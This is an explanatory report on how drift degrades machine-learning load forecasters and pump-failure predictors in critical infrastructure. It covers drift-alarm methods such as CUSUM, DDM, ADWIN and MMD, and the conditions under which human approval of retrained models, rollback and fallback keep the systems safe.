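# Human oversight of adaptive AI models in critical infrastructure: drift alarms, retraining, approval of updates and rollback

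## Adaptive models in critical infrastructure and the case for human approval

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or essential services: electricity, water, transport, telecoms, health care and finance. Much of it depends on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. In a water works, OT includes the controller that opens a valve but not the program that prints the bills. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, uses the definition of OT from the US standards institute NIST. This definition covers programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, which includes building management and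 fire control as well as power plants.

The organisations that run critical infrastructure, here called operators, have added machine-learning models to their systems. These models fit a statistical relation to past data and apply it to new data, where it may no longer hold. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand may become less accurate after households buy heat pumps or a data centre opens. Drift is a change after deployment in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome it predicts. Degradation is a fall in performance large enough to matter for the task, whether or not drift caused it. When a model degrades, the operator can retrain or replace it. A person may have to approve the new version before it goes live, and much of the case for letting these models change depends on that approval.

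### What the models do

Most adaptive models in critical infrastructure are small predictive models that have little in common with chatbots. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models in the layers of an industrial network that run from sensors up to site-wide supervision, and they place large language models mostly in the business systems above.

Forecasting demand for electricity, or load, is the most straightforward use. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is rolling out a Google weather model, WeatherNext 2, to improve weather-dependent load forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The savings of millions of dollars a year in Google Cloud's announcement (2026) are projections. In the same announcement, the utility's finance chief, Tami Wilson, explained that if a forecast is too high, the utility pays for fuel and operations it does not need, and if it is too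 low, the utility has to buy electricity on the spot market, where a single degree of temperature can cost up to $100,000 an hour on the coldest winter day.

The grid operator ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of Texas's electric load, describes two forecasting systems used in the state in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. An ensemble averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network supplies additional forecasts for some extreme weather.

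Other models look for equipment that is about to fail. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify potential equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety. This is the company's own account and includes no accuracy figures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* collects reporting on such uses of AI.

Anomaly detectors, a closely related kind of model, flag readings that differ from the usual pattern, whether or not anyone can yet name the fault. In August 2025, ERCOT was developing one to catch wrong prices in its real-time market. It had traced most of these errors to faulty input data. Its existing method relied on fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

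Models also recommend adjustments to control-room operators, who make or ignore them. Less often, a model operates the controls itself. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings without waiting for human approval. In RAND's simulation of one very cold week in Europe, this software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The distinction between advising and acting matters for oversight because people can reject a recommendation before anything changes, but they have to notice an automatic adjustment before they can respond to it.

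### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning models

A frozen model keeps the parameters (the numbers set during training) that it had when it entered service. A periodically retrained model is frozen between releases, and the operator fits each new version to newer data. A continuously learning model adjusts its parameters as each new outcome arrives, so it has no versions in the ordinary sense. The term "adaptive model" covers both periodically retrained and continuously learning models.

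Research on load forecasting includes examples of both scheduled retraining and retraining triggered by drift. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trained new models every month on two of its datasets, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training. For a third dataset, it trained the models once and did not update them. In one test, on district heating in Munich, *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) fitted models to 2020 data and ran them over 2021 to 2024. It left one set unchanged and retrained the other from scratch on the preceding year of observations each time a statistical detector reported drift.

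ERCOT's forecasting tools issue new predictions every hour, but a model with fixed parameters can do that too, since only the inputs need to change. ERCOT writes that its models need tuning "on a continuous basis" because the grid keeps evolving, sometimes very fast. That describes continual work by engineers, not software that changes its own parameters overnight.

When an operator retrains a model, a person can examine the finished candidate and reject it. Continuous learning produces no finished candidate to review. A person can instead approve in advance the range within which the model may change and the tests each change must pass, or switch the model off after it has changed.

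Freezing a model does not remove the problem either. A utility could leave its load forecaster untouched for years while the vendor of the weather model that feeds it releases a new version. The forecaster's outputs would then change even though its parameters had not.

### The parties

Five parties are involved in an update. The vendor (Google, in the South Carolina case) supplies or hosts the model. The operator (Santee Cooper) runs the infrastructure and bears the cost when the forecast is wrong. Control-room operators use the output hour by hour. The approver is whoever has the authority to accept or refuse a model before live use, such as an engineer, a manager or a committee. The regulator sets rules and can demand evidence that the operator followed them.

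People in these roles do not always have the power one would expect. European grid companies publish day-ahead load forecasts that others rely on, but, as *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out, the parameters behind them are not public, so no outside user can retrain the forecaster. An operator that buys a closed model from a vendor is in much the same position and can do little more than correct the output or stop using it.

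In the United States at least, regulators are still finding out how utilities are using AI. According to a legal overview published by Mondaq (2026), Arizona's was the only state commission with a formal examination of AI in the energy industry as of August. New York followed in September, when its Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose the procedures that govern it, Utility Dive reported. Mandatory reliability standards already require formal change management for systems with access to important grid equipment, and according to the Mondaq overview, operators may find this hard to satisfy when a model changes often.

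### Two running examples

Two hypothetical models will make the rest of the argument easier to follow.

The first is a load forecaster for a power grid. Each day it predicts the load for every hour of the next day. Its daily error is the gap between forecast and actual load, as a percentage of actual load, averaged over the 24 hours. This error normally has a mean of 2.0 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A sustained error of 3.0 percent is harmful because the operator would have to keep more generating capacity in reserve or buy more power at short notice. On a grid with a steady load of 10,000 megawatts, the average error would grow from 200 megawatts to 300. The actual load is known the next day.

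The word "sustained" matters because a single day's error can be high by chance. An error of 3.0 percent lies two standard deviations above the mean. If daily errors follow a normal distribution, about one day in 44 will reach that level by chance, or roughly eight days a year, even when the model is working properly. Assuming a normal distribution is a simplification, but it has precedent. A prototype by the New England grid operator, ISO-NE (2026), models hourly load-forecast errors as normally distributed within groups of similar days. A daily average of absolute errors is a slightly different quantity, partly because it cannot fall below zero. Real errors also cluster, since a heat wave that spoils Monday's forecast may spoil Tuesday's.

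Saying that the load is "known the next day" is also a simplification. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* uses European data in which grid companies report a provisional load within an hour of the operating period and publish a settled figure up to three months later, after re-metering. An operator who retrains promptly therefore trains on figures that may still change.

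A water utility uses the second model to estimate which of its pumps will fail in the coming months, based on their vibration, temperature and motor current. The ground truth for these predictions, meaning the correct answers used to score them, takes months to arrive, and some of it never does. If a crew overhauls a pump because the model flagged it, and the pump then runs for years, nobody can tell whether the overhaul prevented a failure or was unnecessary. Failures are also rare, so even a full year of answers may include only a handful of them.

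### One turn of the update cycle

Suppose that in March a large data centre connects to the grid from the first example. Its demand follows a pattern absent from the training data.

Monitoring is the first step. Each morning, software compares the previous day's forecast with the metered load and records the error. Over the following days, the errors are 2.7, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.2 percent. At some point a drift alarm goes off. A drift alarm is a rule that signals when monitored data or errors differ from a baseline by more than a set amount.

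An engineer now has to diagnose the cause. It may be the data centre, but a broken meter or an odd week of weather would produce similar numbers. The cause affects whether to retrain, because retraining on readings from a broken meter would build the fault into the new model. Diagnosis requires records of the model's inputs and outputs, which may be missing. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes one expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why.

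If the data centre is the cause, the operator retrains the model to produce a candidate model, a new version that nobody has yet approved for live use. The engineer has to choose between training on a few weeks of data that include the data centre and several years that do not, and neither is obviously right.

The engineer then tests the candidate on data kept out of training and compares it with the model in service. The candidate may then run in shadow mode, where it receives live data and produces forecasts while operations continue to use the old model. After two weeks, each model has a daily forecast error for the same fourteen days.

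The approver reads the results and accepts or refuses the candidate. If the approver accepts it, the operator releases it, resumes monitoring, and keeps the old model in storage in case of trouble. If the new model performs badly, the operator can use rollback, which returns to an earlier approved version, or fallback, which replaces the model with conventional automation or manual control.

According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), production teams often trigger updates by a fixed schedule or a fixed drift threshold. The industry partner in *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of capacity forecasting for computer systems, retrained every month. Such a schedule needs no alarm or diagnosis, and it produces a new candidate model whether or not anything has changed.

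The pump model goes through the same stages, but with much less evidence. There is no error to plot each morning, so monitoring has to rely on the sensor readings and the number of pumps flagged, either of which can shift while the predictions remain good. The test has to rely on old failures, and two weeks in shadow mode would show how often the candidate disagrees with the old model, but not which of them is right.

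### The argument for human approval

Operators and their advisers understandably want a person in this cycle. Mondaq's overview recommends that power generators require a human in the loop for safety-critical decisions. According to Utility Dive, Wilson of Santee Cooper told reporters that the utility wants to "automate the routine" without automating accountability or risk management. Neither statement explains how human involvement would prevent harm. The argument that it would do so depends on five premises.

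1. Harmful degradation shows up in time for someone to act on it.
2. Retraining and testing yield a model that is known to be better than the one in service.
3. Every material change to the model reaches a person who can refuse it.
4. That person can tell a bad model from a good one.
5. Refusal or reversal leaves the system safe.

If all five hold, a harmful model either never enters service or leaves it before doing serious damage. If any one fails, the argument fails too. For example, an approver with excellent judgement cannot stop a harmful change that never reaches her, and a prompt alarm is no help if every available replacement is worse. Protective relays, spare capacity and luck may still keep the system safe, but its safety would not then be due to the approval.

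The requirement that all five premises hold is stricter than it looks. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together in about 59 percent of cases. Independence is a generous assumption for the load forecaster and a poor one for the pump model, where missing ground truth weakens the first, second and fourth premises at once. Without ground truth, the operator cannot see the degradation, cannot show that the candidate is better, and can give the approver little evidence to tell a good model from a bad one.

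The second premise also requires more than a good score, because a model can do well on its own data and still cause trouble for other operators. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that overall performance began to slip as more of the grid's operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. Testing one operator's candidate model against that operator's own records would not reveal this.

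The fifth premise is the easiest to take for granted, because refusing a change sounds cautious. In the load example, refusing is risky. The candidate exists because the model in service has degraded, and an approver who refuses it, or takes a month to decide, leaves the grid with forecasts that are 3.0 percent out. Rolling back does not help either, because the earlier version was also trained before the data centre arrived. The remaining option is fallback, which is only as good as the conventional forecast, or the people, that the operator has kept ready.

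## Drift: how a deployed model becomes less accurate

The first premise in the case for human approval is that harmful degradation shows up in time for someone to act on it. Whether and how quickly it shows up depends on what has changed.

### What can change

A predictive model estimates an outcome, Y, from inputs, X. For the load forecaster, X includes the hour, the day of the week, the forecast temperature and recent load, and Y is tomorrow's load. For the pump model, X is the sensor readings and Y is whether the pump fails in the next six months. Training fits the model to the training data's P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

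If a region starts to have more hot days, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. If pumps across a water works begin to fail more often, the outcome rate, P(Y), has changed. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide to machine learning in radiology, calls this prior probability shift. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), so that the same inputs lead to a different outcome. For example, after many households buy heat pumps, a freezing January evening brings more electrical load than it once did.

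The meaning of "prior probability shift" varies between sources. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, uses the term for a change in the model's predictions, not in the true outcomes. The difference matters because a degrading model's predictions can stay steady while real failures double.

The three probabilities are also linked. P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|X) times P(X) over all inputs, so it cannot change unless at least one of the others does. Suppose that 2 percent of pumps are about to fail, and that 80 percent of failing pumps vibrate strongly, as do 5 percent of healthy ones. A strongly vibrating pump then has about a 25 percent chance of failing. If the pumps age until 4 percent are about to fail, and the same proportions of failing and healthy pumps vibrate strongly, that chance rises to 40 percent. A model that still predicts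 25 percent badly underestimates the risk. The share of all pumps that vibrate strongly rises only from 6.5 to 8 percent, which an engineer watching the sensor data could easily miss.

### Drift without degradation, and the reverse

A model's average error is its error on each kind of input, weighted by how often that input occurs. A change in the mix of inputs therefore raises the average only if inputs the model handles less well become more common. Suppose the load forecaster is off by 1.5 percent on mild days and 3.0 percent on hot ones, and one day in three is hot. Its average error is 2.0 percent. If two days in three become hot, the average rises to 2.5 percent, even though the model is still as accurate on each kind of day. If mild days become more common instead, the average falls. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of day, neither shift would change the average.

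Concept drift usually does harm, though it may be too small to matter or confined to inputs that rarely occur. It is also harder to notice than covariate shift. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) write in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, whereas repairing concept drift typically requires labelled data (inputs paired with known outcomes). For the pump model, those outcomes take months to arrive.

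In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) write that "not all distribution shifts are harmful, and not all failures manifest as detectable shifts". An operator who retrains whenever the input distribution shifts will therefore retrain too often and still miss some failures.

### Faults that look like drift

A broken sensor also changes the data a model receives. Leest and colleagues call this "unnatural" drift, along with missing values and data in the wrong format. Natural drift comes from changes in the outside world. It is more useful to keep the word "drift" for the natural kind and call the rest faults, because retraining can adapt a model to a new pattern of demand, but a technician has to fix a broken sensor.

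One example is a shopping website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. The cause could also be a data format that someone changed without telling anyone. The alarm is the same in all three cases, and the engineer can tell them apart only by using records from outside the model, such as error logs and the marketing calendar.

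Australia's electricity market had a fault of this sort on 19 August 2025. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025) quotes the market operator, AEMO, as saying that after a forecasting provider updated its software, the forecasts for 34 wind and solar plants were wrongly set to zero for half an hour around midday. AEMO's systems gave the affected plants a target of 0 megawatts, but many kept generating, according to an earlier AEMO report that WattClarity also quotes. The surplus of about 1,550 megawatts pushed the grid's frequency above its normal limit of 50.15 hertz. Neither the weather nor the plants had changed. A row of exact zeros is easy to recognise as a fault, but a meter that reads a few percent low is harder to spot, and somebody who falsifies readings on purpose can keep them within the normal range.

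Correcting a faulty sensor can make a model less accurate if the model was trained on the faulty readings. Suppose a pump model treats a high motor current for a given flow as a sign of wear. For years the flow meter has read 5 percent low, showing 950 litres a second when the true flow is 1,000. After a technician recalibrates the meter, the pump appears to move more water for the same current, so a worn pump looks healthier to the model than it is.

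This is concept drift in the recorded data, since the same reading now goes with a different risk of failure, even though the pump itself hasn't changed. The operator could wait for enough new data to retrain, but it would be much quicker to scale up the old readings and retrain on those, or to scale down the new ones before they reach the model. Either fix requires a record of the date and size of the correction.

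### Heatwaves and data centres

A heatwave hotter than any day in the training data can make load forecasts less accurate without any drift. One extreme week can occur in an unchanged climate, and the relation between temperature and load may not have changed either. But the model has no data from such temperatures, so it has to extend a pattern from cooler days. Load climbs steeply as people switch on air conditioners, then flattens once nearly all of them are running at full power. A model that extends the steep part forecasts too much load. A model built from decision trees tends to repeat the load of the hottest days in its training data, so it may forecast too little.

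Hot weather also causes forecast errors that don't come from the load model. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, lists every day when its day-ahead forecast of load at the peak hour was off by more than 3 percent. There were eight in June 2026, with errors between 3.17 and 7.47 percent. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, attribute all eight to temperatures above or below the forecast or to thunderstorms that cut demand. If they are right, the load model received wrong inputs on those days, and retraining it would not have prevented the errors.

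ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can check such explanations with a "backcast", which its *Load Forecast* describes as rerunning the current model with the weather that actually occurred. If the forecast missed by 3.0 percent and the backcast by 1.5 percent, the weather forecast probably caused much of the error. If both missed by 3.0 percent, the engineer should look at the model.

The kind of drift depends partly on what the operator measures. For example, a new data centre may raise the load on a feeder, the line that carries power to a local area. For a model whose only inputs are the calendar and the weather, this is concept drift, because the load is now higher on the same kind of Tuesday at the same temperature. If the data centre's planned consumption were also an input, the relation between inputs and load might still hold, and only the distribution of the inputs, P(X), would have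 changed. Adding the missing variable may then be a better fix than retraining the model on the old ones.

Planned consumption is hard to obtain, though. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports that, as of February 2025, ERCOT had approved 2,805 megawatts for a group of data centres already connected to its grid but had never observed them use more than 1,397 megawatts, about half. A forecaster that assumed they would use the full approved amount would have overestimated demand by up to 1,400 megawatts.

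PJM's planners made the opposite error in the Dominion zone, which covers much of Virginia. They forecast that large new loads would reach 4,970 megawatts at the July 2025 peak, but utilities reported 5,563, about 12 percent more. The error varied between zones. PJM (2026) gives a forecast of 1,761 megawatts against 1,726 observed for American Electric Power, and 546 against 623 for Commonwealth Edison, where the load was about 14 percent above the forecast. These are long-term planning forecasts, not the ones a control room uses from day to day, and Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, warns that they may include other large customers besides data centres, but the figures show how large the missing variable can be.

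Some large customers also change their demand because of what they expect the grid to do. Cryptocurrency miners in Texas cut their consumption on summer afternoons when they expect a monthly peak, since their use during those peaks determines part of what they pay for transmission. Butler concludes that ERCOT should predict when the market expects the peak, whether or not it comes then. ERCOT trains the machine-learning models for these customers from scratch at the start of each day, so their parameters change overnight. This keeps the training data current, but miners respond differently in summer and winter, so the most recent weeks are a poor guide when the season changes. ERCOT can still meter the miners' use and score its forecast against it, however much their expectations changed the outcome.

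### When a correct warning removes the evidence

The pump model has no such safety net. If it works, it removes the very failures that would have proved it right.

In a hypothetical water utility with 200 pumps, 10 would fail in the next six months if nobody intervened. The model flags 12 pumps, of which eight were about to fail and four were fine. A crew overhauls all 12, which prevents the eight failures. The two pumps that the model missed then break down.

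If the model has degraded so badly that it picks 12 pumps at random, the crew still overhauls all 12, even though on average fewer than one of them was about to fail.

| Over six months | Working model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps flagged and overhauled | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged pumps that would have failed | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Failures recorded among flagged pumps | 0 | 0 |
| Failures recorded among the other pumps | 2 | 9 or 10 |

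The working model caught eight out of ten failures, and two thirds of its warnings were correct. But for the pumps it flagged, the record shows 12 warnings and no failures, the same as for the useless model. Someone who scored the working model on that record would conclude that every warning was false and that it had missed every real failure.

The only visible difference is in the pumps that nobody flagged, and it takes months to appear. It is fairly plain when the model fails completely, as here, but a partial decline is much harder to see. If failures among unflagged pumps average two per half-year and occur independently, five or more will occur by chance in about one half-year out of 19, even when the model is working perfectly.

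Retraining on incomplete records can then make the model itself faulty. The utility's database shows 12 pumps with worrying vibration, none of which failed. Unless it also shows that a crew overhauled them, the training software will treat them as healthy pumps. The new model learns that strong vibration is harmless and stops flagging it. Pumps start to fail again, and by then the operator may have archived the version that could have predicted the failures. Leest and colleagues include this kind of feedback, in which a model's outputs affect its later data, among the things operators should monitor.

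Part of the remedy is for the utility to record each overhaul and mark what would have happened to the pump without it as "unknown" rather than "no failure". The utility can also have the crew inspect the parts they remove. A cracked bearing is good evidence that the warning was right, but wear is ambiguous, since a worn bearing might have lasted another two years. The cleanest test would be to leave a random sample of flagged pumps alone and see how many fail. A utility might do that with pumps that have a spare, but could hardly do it with the only pump supplying a hospital.

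### Measured cases

The best-documented case of sudden concept drift in electricity is the lockdown of 2020. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the type of model that their employer, the French utility EDF, used as its main forecasting tool. They trained it on data up to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 percent from September to mid-March, 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown, and 3.12 percent from mid-April to early June.

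The model became less accurate because people changed what they did on ordinary weekdays, which came to resemble Saturdays. The temperatures and the calendar were normal, and the three researchers gave the model observed temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in weather forecasts played no part. The model's inputs also included the load from the previous day and week, which fell, but it still predicted too much. The obvious correction, treating every day as a Saturday, gave an error of 6.09 percent in the first month, which was worse than leaving the model alone. A version that adjusted itself quickly from the start of the lockdown reduced the error to 2.73 percent, still about twice the normal error.

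Measuring the missing variable helped here too. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) added data on people's movements to several forecasting models and reports that accuracy during lockdown improved by nearly 25 to 40 percent. Adapting to a temporary change can make later forecasts less accurate. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), year-ahead forecasts made in spring 2020 carried the low lockdown demand forward and stayed too low for much of the following year.

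Rooftop solar produces smaller versions of the same problem. Panels on houses reduce demand on the grid, so a load forecast depends partly on how much sunlight reaches them. On 25 January 2026, nearly two feet of snow fell on New England and stayed on the panels for days because the temperature remained below freezing (George, 2026, *System & Market Operations Report*). Over the cold spell, small-scale solar produced only 41 percent of the output predicted by forecasts that allowed for cloud but not snow, according to ISO Newswire's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026). The effect of this solar error on the load forecast would depend on what corrections the grid operator, ISO-NE, made. In March, ISO-NE acknowledged that its prototype for estimating uncertainty in load forecasts did not explicitly capture errors caused by solar, and said that a fix was under way.

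Beyond these single episodes, the broadest attempt to measure how models age is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They combined four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, making 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on one year of data ending at a random date and testing it on data from a later random date. They divided the squared error at the later date by the squared error at training time. They reported degradation in 91 percent of the pairs.

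The 91 percent figure is not the share of deployed models that fail. Vela and colleagues do not say how large an increase in error counted as degradation. The deployments were simulations in which nobody maintained the model, and none of the data came from a power grid or a water works. However, they chose datasets without abrupt changes, and only pairs of model and dataset in which the model started out reasonably accurate, so the result does not come from selecting extreme cases.

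Some models worsened gradually, while others stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error barely changed, but the spread between good and bad predictions widened. An operator who tracks only the average error would miss this. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, so a model could appear to recover even though no one had changed it.

Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can trigger ageing but not fully explain it, because a linear model remained accurate on a dataset where a neural network became much less accurate. That conclusion seems too strong. If the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes had stayed the same, a frozen model's expected error would have too, apart from the advantage of being tested on days close to its training period. The comparison shows that models differ in how sensitive they are to changes too subtle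 to see in a plot of the data. This is still a problem for operators, who may see no sign of these changes in the inputs.

More recent reviews do not supply a better rate, because Naveed and colleagues and Leest and colleagues set out to classify what can go wrong and how to monitor it rather than to count how many deployed models degrade. Grid operators' own error reports come closer to a field measurement. At PJM, the average day-ahead error across all hours was 1.63 percent in June 2026. Smith and Kimmel's reports gave 1.73 percent in January, 1.76 in February and 1.44 in April, and Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, gave 1.75 for March. These figures show no steady loss of accuracy, even on a grid where data centres are growing fast. But PJM's engineers presumably adjusted their models during this period, so the figures do not show how quickly the forecast would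 worsen if left alone.

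## Drift alarms and their errors

An operator usually learns that a model has degraded when a drift alarm goes off. The alarm may also go off when nothing is wrong, and when the model has degraded, it may go off late or never. Engineers can shorten the delay by lowering the threshold, but then more of the alarms will be false.

Alarm rules differ mainly in the data they need. Rules that track the model's errors require ground truth, while rules that compare recent inputs with older ones do not. A more recent group of tests caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the operator monitors the model.

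### Tracking the model's errors

The load forecaster has a normal daily error of 2.0 percent, and a sustained error of 3.0 percent is harmful. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm on any day when the error reaches 3.0 percent. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from 1954 that adds up smaller excesses over several days. For this forecaster it could use the formula

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 2.5)

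where x_t is the error on day t, in percent, and S starts at zero. The alarm goes off when S rises above 2.0. The figure of 2.5 lies halfway between the normal error and the harmful one. On a normal day the error is below 2.5, so S falls, but never below zero. Without that floor, a good month would build up a large negative balance, and it would take many bad days to cancel it.

| Day | Error, x_t (%) | x_t − 2.5 | S_t |
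|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

On day 7 the sum is exactly 2.0, which is not above the threshold, so the alarm goes off on day 8. The single-day limit of 3.0 percent would have triggered an alarm on day 5. However, the CUSUM helps the engineer estimate when the problem began, which was probably around day 4, when the sum last left zero.

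The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is meant for predictions that are either right or wrong, like those of the pump model. It compares the running error rate with the lowest rate so far (*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, 2026). In its usual form, it signals drift when the current error rate plus its standard error exceeds the lowest rate by three times the standard error at that low point.

Because the running error rate includes every prediction since the last reset, a long good record slows DDM down. If a model has been wrong 10 percent of the time and its error rate suddenly doubles, DDM needs about 240 more predictions to signal drift when the record contains 1,000, and about 640 when it contains 10,000. The method also assumes that the error rate falls or stays level when there is no drift, according to *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025). A model that does worse every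 summer violates that assumption.

Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) avoids the problem of a long history. It keeps a window of recent errors and checks whether any point splits the window into an older and a newer part with significantly different averages. If so, ADWIN signals drift and discards the older part, as *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) describes. The same paper covers Page-Hinkley, which is closely related to CUSUM but measures each error against the running average instead of a fixed figure such as 2.5. The engineer does not have to choose a baseline, but slow degradation raises the average along with the errors and may never trigger the alarm.

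Failures can also go unnoticed because, as Leest and colleagues note, they often occur in small subsets of the inputs and don't show up in overall metrics. Suppose that the load forecaster's error doubles to 4.0 percent between 5 and 9 p.m. and stays the same at other times. The daily average then rises only to 2.33 percent, and the CUSUM above would take about four months, on average, to go off. Those four hours may be when the grid has the least spare capacity. Running a separate alarm for the evening would address this, but each added alarm also produces false alarms.

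### The price of a faster alarm

The single-day limit was three days faster in the example, but it also sets off false alarms when the model is healthy. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, a healthy model reaches 3.0 percent about eight times a year, so an operator with 40 such models would get about 330 false alarms a year. Suppose that 20 real degradations also occur each year across the 40 models, and that each sets off one alarm. Then about 20 of 350 alarms, or roughly 6 percent, are real. Diagnosing the false alarms at half a day each would take about 165 working days a year, and engineers who find that nearly all alarms are false may stop checking them carefully.

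Raising the limit to 3.5 percent removes most false alarms but makes the rule slower than the CUSUM. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Average wait once the error averages 3.0% | False alarms a year, 40 models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any day at 3.0% or more | 2 days | about 330 | 6% |
| Any day at 3.5% or more | about 6 days | about 20 | 50% |
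| CUSUM, threshold 2.0 | about 5 days | about 1 | 95% |

The faster rule detects each real degradation about three days sooner but produces more than 300 extra false alarms a year. That could be worth it if three days of bad forecasts were disastrous, but it would not be worth it for most load forecasters.

The table understates the CUSUM's false alarms because real errors cluster. Clustering does not change how many days a year exceed 3.0 percent on average, so the single-day limit still gives about 330 false alarms. But it makes runs of bad days more common, and a CUSUM adds up the errors from those days. Four hot days in a row at 3.1 percent would set it off. If the correlation between one day's error and the next is 0.5, a rough calculation gives about one false alarm per model per year instead of one in 40 years. The CUSUM would still do better than the single-day limit, but only about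 a third of its alarms would be real.

Errors in the weather forecast can also cause false drift alarms. PJM's staff blamed the weather for eight misses by its load model in June 2026. An alarm set at 3 percent would have sent someone to look for a fault in the model after each one. Scoring the model on a backcast, which uses the actual weather, would remove many of these alarms.

### Comparing inputs

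*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that tracking a model's errors is impractical when the true answers take a long time to arrive. The usual alternative is to monitor the model's inputs or predictions, assuming that a change in them may indicate degradation. Naveed and colleagues describe such changes as proxies for performance, which operators use because the true answers are often unavailable while the model is running.

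The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one input at a time. For every possible value, it calculates the share of readings at or below that value in an old sample and in a new one. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50 percent of last year's hourly temperatures were at or below 15 degrees and 58 percent of this month's are, the statistic is at least 8 percentage points.

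With a year of hourly readings in the old sample and a month in the new one, any gap above about 5 points is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Almost every month differs from the full year by more than that, so the season alone would set off the test most of the time. Comparing this July with last July would help, but two Julys can differ even when nothing is wrong. Hourly temperatures are also far from independent, so the test overstates the significance of gaps. Leest and colleagues report that such tests alert too often unless engineers build in some knowledge of what is normal.

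False alarms become more likely as the software tests more inputs. If a model has 20 independent inputs and the software tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64 percent.

Small samples have the opposite problem. In the earlier pump example, the share of strongly vibrating pumps rose from 6.5 to 8 percent as the risk of failure doubled. Among 200 pumps, that is an increase from 13 to 16. Chance alone often produces a difference of three pumps, so no test on that input could reliably detect the change.

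Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. For old data points x and x′ and new ones y and y′, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the old and new data come from the same distribution, points are as similar across the two samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. This comparison can reveal a change that single-input tests miss. For example, a pump's vibration and temperature might each stay within their usual range but no longer rise together. But the engineer must choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can hide a real change.

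Neither method uses the outcome, Y, so neither can detect concept drift that doesn't change the inputs. *What Changed?* (2026) tested D3, a detector that uses only inputs, alongside several that track errors. D3 produced no false alarms, but it missed every case of concept drift.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, found a similar weakness in software that detects attacks on computer networks. They tested several input monitors, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD, on three public datasets of network traffic. Better input monitors did not improve decisions about releasing retrained models in any condition they tried. They attribute this to such monitors being "blind to model degradation". This evidence is indirect because the study assessed the quality of later decisions, not how many degradations each monitor missed, but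 it agrees with the D3 result and with the definition of concept drift.

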